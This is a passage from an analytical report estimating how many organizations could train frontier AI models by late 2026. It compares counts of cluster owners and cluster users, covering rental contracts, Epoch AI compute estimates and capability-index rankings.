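| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |

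An amended filing raised the Google minimum to $121.3 billion, as Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports.

The spending minimums are evidence of a lasting relationship, but they mainly protect the supplier, because Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. The table shows when Anthropic can leave, not when a supplier can withdraw. A spending commitment also doesn't reserve a particular cluster, so even if an analyst converts the $110 billion into a number of chips, Anthropic may not be able to use them together.

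**Priority in a shortage.** Contracts often compensate a tenant for missing chips with money, which is little help if it needs a frontier cluster and can't find another one. If SpaceX had delivered too few chips to Google, Google could have paid less or left, but the reported terms gave it no way to get the missing chips. Anthropic can likewise cancel parts of its Microsoft agreement that cover undelivered capacity.

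This risk is greater when the owner is also a competitor, as all four suppliers in the table are to some degree. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first, and could learn about its business from its use of their services. Anthropic has an obvious reason to list every risk to investors, so the warning isn't evidence that any of the three has done either. But Google also has its own lab to supply, so in any shortage it could have to choose between that lab and Anthropic.

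Rented chips should count toward a user's training capacity if the user has exclusive use of enough of them in one cluster, and if nobody can take them back before a normal training run would finish. Anthropic's SpaceX chips only just meet the second condition in early December 2026, since neither agreement can end before April. They may no longer meet it by February if SpaceX gives notice as soon as it can. Contracts for inference capacity can be shorter, because a developer can move inference between suppliers more easily than a training run.

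### Choosing between owners and users

The best argument for counting owners is that they can change who uses their clusters. SpaceX made this point in June, when staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether it had considered publishing its agreements with Anthropic. It replied that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to others, given the shortage, or use it for its own models.

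SpaceX was arguing that its business didn't substantially depend on its contract with Anthropic, since a company normally has to file any contract on which its business does. Its later results make the claim harder to accept. In the third quarter, a single customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic. Even if SpaceX has the right to end Anthropic's access, it may be reluctant to lose that revenue. It may well find other customers, but it would have to find them quickly.

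Amazon has even more reason to keep Anthropic as a tenant. Besides receiving minimum payments, it owns shares in Anthropic and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more as the company reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google also owns shares and has offered further financing. These ties make it unlikely that either company would suddenly take back a large cluster, though a conflict is still possible.

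There are also practical reasons to record owners. Outsiders can identify owners at more sites than they can identify users, and ownership of a cluster changes less often than rental agreements do. A government that wants to inspect clusters, or to require reports about them as Executive Order 14110 did, can also find the owner more easily than the user.

Users, however, decide what to train and keep the resulting model. Google's contract leaves it with full ownership of its models and data, even though SpaceX owns the chips. A list of owners that includes Oracle and leaves out OpenAI is therefore wrong as a list of who can produce the next frontier model, though it would better show which companies could deny computing to a frontier developer.

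A large user can also protect itself by renting from several owners. If SpaceX withdrew all its chips, Anthropic would still have New Carlisle, which meets the upper requirement by itself. If Oracle withdrew from Abilene, OpenAI would still have its parts of Fairwater Atlanta and the linked site in Wisconsin. Neither company depends on one owner for all its computing, although losing one could delay a training run or leave too few chips to serve customers.

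Anthropic depends more on Amazon than on SpaceX. Without Amazon, it would lose New Carlisle and two sites in Mississippi. If the SpaceX rental has also ended by mid-2027, Anthropic would then need to find a large enough cluster among its new leased data centers or the chips it rents from Google and Microsoft.

A capacity-based count should therefore credit computing to its users, and list for each user the owners it depends on and the earliest date they could withdraw that computing. For SpaceXAI, the count should note when the company could reclaim computing from its users. SpaceXAI may currently control too little of Colossus 2 to meet the upper requirement, but if it gave notice to Anthropic and Google as soon as their contracts allow, it would have nearly the whole site back by the end of May 2027.

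## Estimating how much of the computing goes to frontier development

Even a company with full control of its chips usually trains its next model on a small share of them. Cloud companies rent many of their chips to customers. Google and Meta also use many for the software that picks which posts, videos and advertisements people see. The rest go to the company's frontier lab, which uses much of that computing for inference and much of what remains for experiments. The final training run for a released model may need only a few percent of the company's chips.

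Some of these uses are much easier to stop than others. A lab can pause its experiments within days. It can cut back on inference only by serving its users less, and its parent company can take chips away from advertising only by giving up revenue. The owner of chips rented to a customer can't take them back until the contract allows it. A count of who could train a frontier model should therefore subtract chips rented to others, but not chips a lab uses for experiments.

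### Five labs in December 2025

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing five leading labs had for research, training and inference combined. The figures for Google DeepMind and for Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's frontier AI division, exclude computing that their parent companies use for other things. The last column shows the top of each range divided by the bottom.

| Lab | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range | Ratio |
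|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

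The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into H100e by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at about that time, since OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts. The main doubt is whether OpenAI meant IT power or the power of whole facilities. The researchers give a 90% probability to IT power, partly because the other reading gives a surprisingly low total of just over a million H100e. As a check, they divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the rental prices of the time and got 1.64 million H100e, very close to the main estimate.

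Anthropic hasn't published its power capacity. The 2025 estimate relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an obvious motive to understate its rival's capacity. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI was presenting computing capacity to investors as its advantage over Anthropic. Epoch's researchers therefore allow for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. They also assume that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per megawatt, but raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

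Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, but had about three quarters of OpenAI's power according to the memo. The lower spending suggests that the memo's figure may be too high, though Anthropic may have paid less per chip or added most of its capacity late in the year. However, Amazon's New Carlisle site alone had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and a Mississippi site that Anthropic probably also used had another 200,000. Anthropic rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs as well, so a total above a million H100e is plausible.

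For the end of 2024 the researchers had no power figure for Anthropic at all and used spending alone:

> H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

At a price of $1.95 an hour each, a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year pays for about 209,000 H100e. That would mean Anthropic's computing grew nearly sixfold during 2025. Some of that growth could be an artifact of switching from spending data to power data, since Anthropic looks much larger relative to OpenAI in the memo's power figures for 2025 than in the two companies' reported spending.

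SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest because the researchers could add up known clusters. Colossus 1 had 276,000 H100e and the first group of chips at Colossus 2 had 278,000, for a total of 554,000. Smaller sites and rented chips added roughly 60,000. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher total of 635,000 and a one-in-three chance that part of the second group at Colossus 2 was already running by December.

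### From Google's fleet to Google DeepMind

The estimate for Google requires the most deductions. The table shows Epoch AI's median estimates, starting with the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 and ending with those Google DeepMind used.

| Step | Share | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owned | | 4.98 million |
| Chips installed and running | 69% of those owned | 3.42 million |
| Google Cloud | 50% of those running | 1.71 million |
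| Gemini for business customers | 35% of Cloud | 0.60 million |
| Google's internal uses | 50% of those running | 1.71 million |
| DeepMind research and consumer Gemini | 57% of internal uses | 0.97 million |
| Google DeepMind in total | 46% of those running | 1.58 million |

The first deduction is large because Google was buying chips quickly. Epoch AI counts a chip as owned when its maker books the sale, and installation takes roughly six weeks to six months after that. In a fleet that more than triples in a year, the chips not yet installed can easily be 30% of the total.

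The 50% for Google Cloud comes from Google's chief financial officer, who said that about half of the company's computing for machine learning went to Cloud in 2025. Part of that half should not be subtracted, because Google Cloud also runs Gemini for paying companies. Epoch's researchers doubt that this use of Gemini took more than a million H100e, because Google seemed to have a smaller share of the business market than Anthropic, and Anthropic probably used less than a million for all of its inference.

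The 57% is the weakest number in the calculation. One clue is that Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 under "Alphabet-level activities", which consist mostly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, including about $8 billion on computing. Google also pays less per chip, since it designs its own and doesn't pay a cloud company's markup. On that basis, DeepMind could well have had about a million H100e for research alone. But Google presumably also needs a lot of computing for its advertising business, which is about as large as Meta's, and for search, maps, translation and self-driving cars.

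The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took 40% of all Google's computing, which is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. Training isn't part of Cloud, so it would take up four fifths of the half that Google uses internally, leaving only a fifth of that half for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and everything else.

Combining these guesses, Epoch's researchers estimate that DeepMind used between 32% and 67% of the running chips. If the running fleet is held at 3.42 million H100e, the uncertainty in that share alone puts DeepMind's total anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3 million, which is most of the range in the earlier table. Better counts of Google's chips would therefore improve the estimate very little. The estimate would improve more if Google disclosed who uses them.

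Meta's range is wide for the same reason. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch's researchers assign 52% of these to the frontier lab and add about 90,000 rented from cloud companies. The evidence for the 52% is thin. Early in 2025, Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes recommendations, rather than to generative AI. A few months later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Industry analysts, speaking in passing on a podcast, put the recommendation systems at 50–60% of Meta's chips. The researchers allow for a lab share from 33% to 80% and say the estimate is rough.

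The uncertainty has little effect on whether Google DeepMind and Meta meet the two compute requirements. Even the low ends of their ranges, about 1.0 million and 606,000 H100e, are above the upper requirement of 480,000, though each company would still need to be able to use enough of those chips together.

### Research and inference inside a lab

OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, which would leave about 900,000 H100e for research. Research had a much larger share in 2024, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing and $2 billion on inference, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an earlier Epoch AI analysis. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

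Anthropic has kept more of its computing for research than OpenAI has. According to Epoch AI, it reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, about 60% of its reported $6.8 billion spending on cloud computing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. OpenAI has around a billion users, many more than Anthropic, which may explain much of the difference.

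Some of the computing Anthropic uses for inference would be hard to switch to training, even in an emergency. Roughly a tenth of its 2025 computing served customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic pays for those chips, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total, but the cloud company may control them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they allocate computing, and included some of Anthropic's own figures. Between July 13 and 20, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are shares of research computing, not of Anthropic's total computing, and the two categories may overlap.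 Neither figure shows how much went to a final training run. One week would be a poor sample for that anyway, since a lab's allocation must be very different during a large run.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stated reason for publishing is to narrow the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows. The company added that computing is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But outsiders still have to trust what companies say about how they allocate it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job it runs, with the chip-hours, the type of work and the person or system that started it, and publish the totals. They argue that simple logging would be too easy to cheat if a slowdown depended on it, but that stronger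 audits could keep the error to about 6%, which would be far more accurate than what is now known about Google or Meta.

### The final run and the experiments before it

A final training run can take up very little of a large lab's year. The lower requirement of 32,000 H100s for 90 days comes to about 7,900 H100-years:

> 32,000 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 7,900

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 0.7% of the computing that Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e could provide in a year. Kaplan wrote that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. A run at the upper requirement would use about 10% of the year's computing.

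In late 2024, Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier training, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. Meta never released that model, so if a final run is one that produces a released model, all of the computing for Behemoth also counts as experiments.

Annual shares can make a large run look easier than it is, because the chips have to be available at the same time. If Anthropic was using 60% of its chips for research at the end of 2025, in line with its spending, it had about 710,000 H100e for research. A three-month run on 480,000 H100e would have used two thirds of them for its full length. The same run would have used 78% of all SpaceXAI's chips, leaving little for experiments or for users of Grok.

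So why do labs spend so much more on experiments than on final runs? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a simple account. Researchers come up with ideas for better training and write the code, and then need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

> rate of progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

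Labor here includes work by AI systems. By this formula, a newcomer with equally good researchers but a tenth of the computing would improve its methods about 35% as fast. The exponents are guesses, and a newcomer can also copy what others publish, but having less computing still seems likely to slow a company's research. This matters for interpreting the lower requirement, because a company with one cluster of 32,000 H100s could do a frontier-sized run but would have no computing left for the experiments that make such a run worth doing.

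Tadepalli's own use of the formula supports the same point. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. After accounting for the growth in Anthropic's research computing, Tadepalli lowers that estimate to less than half.

### Spending since December 2025

The chip estimates are almost a year old, and the fleets have grown a lot since then. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than half the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025, although some of the new chips may be for other companies. Until someone updates the estimates, spending is the best public guide to how the labs have grown.

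| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $18.8 billion in nine months |
| OpenAI | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | About $50 billion planned |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described its plan in testimony. Sacra, which researches private companies, takes Anthropic's spending for the first nine months of 2026 from the company's results, and puts spending in the same months of 2025 at $4.4 billion. The 2026 figure includes infrastructure as well as computing, so it may not be strictly comparable with the earlier years.

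Anthropic's compute spending is catching up with OpenAI's. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

Converting Anthropic's bill into chips has become harder, because the company now pays very different prices for computing under different contracts. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill went to short-term computing, which costs significantly more than a multi-year contract. Google's rental from SpaceX works out at about $4.60 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic paid that much, $5.0 billion would have bought it about 500,000 H100e for the quarter. At the $1.95 Epoch AI assumed for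 2024, the same money would have bought nearly 1.2 million. Ignoring the price difference could therefore overstate Anthropic's computing by several hundred thousand H100e.

The high price also makes it harder for new companies to enter. Computing costs were 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. Anthropic can afford this because its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. A newcomer that needed a cluster quickly would have to bid against it, probably with little revenue.

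### Who uses the rest of the world's AI computing

The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips took one quarter to install, so the five labs used about 38%. If installation took two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and 6.1 million would be just over half. But slower installation would also have left Google and Meta with fewer running chips. If we use the low ends of Epoch's ranges for the share installed, 55% for Google and 62% for Meta, the five labs' total falls to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the 12 million. The labs' share is therefore under half in both cases, though only narrowly in the second.

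On the one-quarter assumption, roughly 10 million H100e were running for users other than the frontier labs. The labs' parent companies accounted for some of this. Meta used about 800,000 for recommendations and other work, and Google had about 1.8 million outside DeepMind, some of which it rented to Anthropic. The rest is harder to trace. Likely users include less advanced model developers, companies that run open-weight models (ones anybody can download), and developers of AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Epoch AI doesn't know how much Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI labs use.

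Ten million H100e is about 20 times the upper requirement, so the world had more than enough chips for additional frontier developers. But many of the chips were in small groups or far apart, and most were presumably already being used for paid work, so the total doesn't imply that 20 companies had idle frontier clusters. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that owners didn't have much spare capacity.

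The most credible new entrants are therefore large owners that could move their chips from other work. Microsoft or Amazon could do this as cloud contracts expire. They would lose the rental income but wouldn't have to buy anything first. A startup is in a much weaker position because it has to persuade one of these owners to rent to it instead of an existing customer.

This room for newcomers may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's running AI computing at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. These growth rates are simple extrapolations from a short period, and the two companies would need enormous sums to sustain them. Outside forecasts nevertheless put each company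 at 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, which would mean roughly another fourfold increase in OpenAI's computing in one year.

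## Counting the organizations and comparing with counts of released models

At the end of November 2026, between 3 and 12 identifiable organizations had a single site that met the compute requirement, depending on which requirement is used and whether the count covers owners or users. The three requirements are 32,000 H100e (enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days), 160,000 H100e (enough for a run the size of Grok 4's) and 737,500 H100e (half the size of the largest site, Colossus 2, which had 1,475,000).

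### The count by owner

The figures for the five largest sites are Epoch AI's estimates for November 30. Most of the others come from Epoch AI's June table of sites, updated from its log of changes up to November 6 (*AI data centers updates*) and a September copy of the site records on the website of Globaia (2026). Sites added since then may have owners not counted here, so the totals are minimums.

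| Owner | Largest site | H100e | Highest requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | Half the largest |
| Oracle | Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | Half the largest |
| Amazon | New Carlisle | 818,000 | Half the largest |
| Meta | Prometheus | 770,000 | Half the largest |
| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | Half the largest |
| Google | Pryor, Oklahoma | 637,000 | 160,000 |
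| Fluidstack | Lake Mariner, New York | 293,000 | 160,000 |
| CoreWeave | Denton, Texas | 250,000 | 160,000 |
| Huawei | Horinger, China | 81,000 | 32,000 |
| G42 | Lake Mariner, New York | 72,000 | 32,000 |
| Nebius | Vineland, New Jersey | 57,000 | 32,000 |
| Firmus | Melbourne, Australia | 46,000 | 32,000 |

Twelve owners pass at 32,000 H100e, eight at 160,000 and five at half the largest site.

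The lowest total is the least reliable. Alibaba misses the requirement of 32,000 H100e by 115. Globaia's copy lists 213,211 H20s at Alibaba's Zhangbei site. Nvidia slowed these chips down for sale in China, and each equals only about 0.15 H100s, so the site has 31,885 H100e. Epoch AI's June table listed about 130,000 for the same site. The cloud company Nscale has a site in Portugal at almost exactly 32,000, too close to the requirement to tell whether it passes. Four more sites above the requirement had no listed owner in June, and the log lists no owner for a fifth, which opened in the Chinese city of Ulanqab in November. If each of the five belongs to a different company not yet on the list, and Alibaba and Nscale both pass, the total is 19 instead of 12. Epoch AI's database also leaves out many clusters of this size because they are too small.

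At a threshold of 160,000 H100e, the count of owners depends more on when sites open than on errors in their estimated size. CoreWeave's Denton site had about 130,000 H100e in March, and the rest was projected for the end of June. Fluidstack's part of Lake Mariner went from 59,000 to 293,000 in a single step dated October 31. Without those two additions, only six owners pass the threshold. The Emirati company G42 would also pass if the first 250,000 H100e at Stargate UAE opened on December 1, as Epoch AI projected in June. Huawei is unlikely to pass soon, since Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100e for its Horinger site when complete and 151,000 for its other listed site, in Wuhu.

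The list of owners with a site at least half the size of the largest changed during November, though its length stayed the same. Early in the month, Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 H100e, so an owner needed 556,000. Google met that threshold, but Meta, at 536,000, did not. By November 30, Colossus 2 had grown by a third, which raised the threshold. Epoch AI put Meta's Prometheus at 770,000, enough to join the list, while Google dropped off despite losing no chips.

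Epoch AI (2026) projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1,824,000 H100e in late February 2027, which would raise the requirement to 912,000. Of the other sites now running, only Abilene is that large. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was due to reach about 890,000 that month, slightly below that requirement. The count would fall from five to two unless another owner expands sooner than projected.

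Google's figure may be too high. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026) attributes 611,000 of the site's H100e to one building with 315 MW of IT power. The building is almost certainly running, since drone images from September 8 showed its cooling fans spinning. But it would have about 1,940 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,400 at Fluidstack's part of Lake Mariner, which uses Google's much newer TPUv7. Epoch AI lists only older TPUs at Pryor, so the higher ratio is hard to explain. At Lake Mariner's ratio, the whole Pryor site would have about 465,000 H100e, which is still far above 160,000, but Google would then have missed the half-of-largest requirement in early November too.

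### The count by user

The count of users credits each organization with the largest site it has to itself, or with an estimated share of a site it uses with others. The shares of Colossus 2 come from the rental contracts. Microsoft's share of Fairwater Atlanta is unknown, so the one-half used in the table is an assumption.

| User | Site | H100e | Highest requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | Half the largest |
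| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 818,000 | Half the largest |
| Meta | Prometheus | 770,000 | Half the largest |
| Google | Pryor | 637,000 | 160,000 |
| Microsoft | Half of Fairwater Atlanta | 385,000 | 160,000 |
| SpaceXAI | Its share of Colossus 2 | 325,000 | 160,000 |
| G42 | Lake Mariner | 72,000 | 32,000 |
| Reflection | Its share of Colossus 2 | 45,000 | 32,000 |

That makes eight users at 32,000 H100e, six at 160,000 and three at half the largest site.

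Some of these entries rest on weak evidence. Microsoft needs only about a fifth of Fairwater Atlanta to pass the 160,000 threshold, but it may use its part of the site for cloud customers. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of Pryor speculative, but Google would pass without Pryor because the 110,000 chips it rents at Colossus 2 come to about 275,000 H100e. G42's place depends on a building at Lake Mariner whose cooling fans weren't moving in a drone video from May 8, according to the records that Globaia copied. Without that building, G42 has about 20,000 H100e. Reflection's figure is a guess based on its rent.

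Copying the listed users from a database can make the count badly wrong. Epoch AI's satellite explorer names only Anthropic as the user of Colossus 2. Anthropic also rents all of Colossus 1, so following the listing literally would leave SpaceXAI with only a cluster of 11,470 H100e in Atlanta and exclude it from the count at every requirement.

### Which choice changes the total most

| Requirement | Owners | Users |
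|---|---|---|
| 32,000 H100e | 12 | 8 |
| 160,000 H100e | 8 | 6 |
| Half the largest site (737,500) | 5 | 3 |

The size requirement affects the count most. Raising it from 32,000 to half the size of the largest site removes seven organizations when counting owners and five when counting users. Switching from counting owners to counting users removes at most four.

The choice between owners and users has a larger effect on which names appear. With a threshold of half the size of the largest site, Meta is the only company on both lists. With a threshold of 160,000 H100e, switching from owners to users removes Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Fluidstack and adds OpenAI and Anthropic.

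Shared sites also complicate the count of users. If every user got credit for the whole of each site it uses, seven users instead of three would meet the threshold of half the largest site's size. One of the seven would be Reflection, which probably has about 3% of Colossus 2.

Treating linked sites as one cluster would mainly help Google. Its Pryor site has an estimated 637,000 H100e, about 100,000 short of the highest requirement, and in June Google had several other sites of that size. It is unknown whether Google can combine Pryor with another site for one run.

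### Developers with a model above a compute threshold

The simplest model-based count includes every developer that has released a model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP matches the lowest requirement above. As of early December 2026, public evidence supports counting only three developers: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and, less certainly, OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its database above 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning reported two such models that April. The second was probably OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released at the end of February. Anthropic appears to have trained one too, because Kaplan said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that at least one took more.

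Google and Meta are missing from this list because neither has published the total training compute for its recent models, not because they are thought to lack such models. So the count depends heavily on which companies disclose their training compute. Compute figures were often missing even before the current secrecy. For 2023, Epoch AI had them for only 44 of the 70 new base models in its database of notable models.

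A threshold of 10^25 FLOP gives a longer list, but some developers on it relied on another company's training run. A June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's model data, on the web page *Power & grid demand*, includes NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Ultra. NVIDIA made that model by modifying one of Meta's Llama models, so most of the computing behind it was Meta's. A count of clusters avoids this mistake because downloading a model doesn't give a company the chips used to train it.

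### How a fixed threshold inflates the count

A fixed threshold also includes more models every year, even if the frontier is no more crowded than before. Kumar and Manning estimated the size of this effect in April 2025. They assumed that computing for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes by extrapolating the pattern of 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute.

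| Rule | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | | 14–16 a year | 6–35 a year |

In the median forecast, the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP grows more than fivefold in under four years, and the number trained with more than 10^26 grows about fortyfold. But the number of new models trained with close to as much compute as the largest run stays almost flat.

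These are counts of models, and a single developer can account for many of them. Epoch AI's capability data includes 11 OpenAI models from the first eight months of 2026. Epoch AI reduces this problem in its compute forecasts by counting distinct training runs. It counts DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

One of Kumar and Manning's inputs, the largest run's share of all the computing that developers use for released models in a year, comes closer to a count of organizations. At most two developers can have trained at the largest scale if that share is 50%, and at most 20 if it is 5%. In 2023 the largest run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP out of about 1.35 × 10^26, or 37%, so at most one other run could have been that large. For 2025–2028 Kumar and Manning used shares between 5% and 50%, and they expected more developers to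 train at the largest scale.

Epoch AI made a similar forecast a month later of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its more conservative scenario and 80 in its more aggressive one. Like the earlier forecast, it assumed that leading developers would keep making their training runs larger. Anthropic has since advanced the frontier with models below 10^26 FLOP, so the higher numbers now look less likely.

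### Developers near the top of the capability index

A count based on capability doesn't depend on disclosure, because anyone with access to a model can test it. The table shows each developer's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using data Epoch AI collected on September 1, 2026. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese developers.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind the top |
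|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 |

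The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the cutoff distance can be chosen to match a period of progress. Six developers are within 7 points of the top, or about half a year of progress. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are within 3.5 points, and all ten developers in the table are within 14.

This count is as sensitive to its cutoff as the capacity-based one. DeepSeek and Meta miss the 7-point cutoff by about 0.3 points, far less than the error in the scores. The 90% interval for Meta's model runs from 153.4 to 157.8. Six organizations is a fair central estimate, but eight would be just as defensible.

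The ranking also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published a ranking on September 4. Anthropic and OpenAI led there as well, but Meta was third and Google seventh, behind SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. On Epoch AI's index three days earlier, Google was fourth and Meta eighth. Part of the difference may come from newer releases, since Epoch AI's data did not include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both of which were out by September 4.

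### Where the two methods disagree

The count of users at 160,000 H100e and the count of developers within 7 points of the top are both six, but only four organizations are in both: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. Meta and Microsoft are only in the capacity-based count, and Moonshot and Alibaba are only in the model-based one.

Cloud companies account for most of the mismatch between the count of owners and the count of released models. Oracle, CoreWeave and Fluidstack have sites above 160,000 H100e but no model in Epoch AI's capability data. Amazon and Microsoft make models, but their best entries in that data are Nova Pro and Phi-4, both from December 2024 and more than 30 points below the top. Newer models from both companies may be missing. Counting users instead of owners removes all of these companies except Microsoft, whose place depends on how much of its computing goes to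 its own AI lab.

Strong developers without a large listed site are harder to explain. Epoch AI's June table doesn't name Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai as the owner or user of any site, yet all three had a model within 11 points of the top by September. They may need less computing than the requirements assume, and they may also be renting chips at sites whose users aren't publicly known. In June Epoch AI listed about 280,000 H100e at a site in Johor, Malaysia, without naming an owner or user, and projected 490,000 there by October. One tenant at a site like that could add another organization to the count at the 160,000 H100e threshold.

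The records for China are also changing quickly. On October 30 Epoch AI changed the listed owner of a site in Ulanqab from the data center company VNET to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and labeled the change speculative. A week later it cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 H100e to 53,000. A developer's absence from the capacity-based count is therefore much weaker evidence in China than in the US.

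Alibaba's place depends on how H100e treats one chip, the H20. Its Zhangbei site has over 200,000 chips and 169 MW of IT power, and that much power would support about 200,000 H100e with recent Nvidia chips. Because the H20 does arithmetic slowly, the site counts as only 31,885 H100e. It would be considerably more useful than that figure suggests for generating text, where memory matters more.

Other companies' capacity is still under construction. SoftBank owns two Stargate sites that had no chips running in June. G42's site in the UAE could reach 2 million H100e in 2028, and Nscale's site in Portugal could reach about 470,000 in late 2027. Thinking Machines is already within 14 points of the top and appears in the model-based count, but the gigawatt of NVIDIA systems it has announced does not yet appear in the capacity-based count.

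Construction will probably add few companies to the count at the highest requirement. In November, Epoch AI listed the five sites with the most planned power as Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle, Stargate New Mexico, Meta's Hyperion and Colossus 2. Their owners are Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and SpaceXAI, the same five companies that own the largest sites today.

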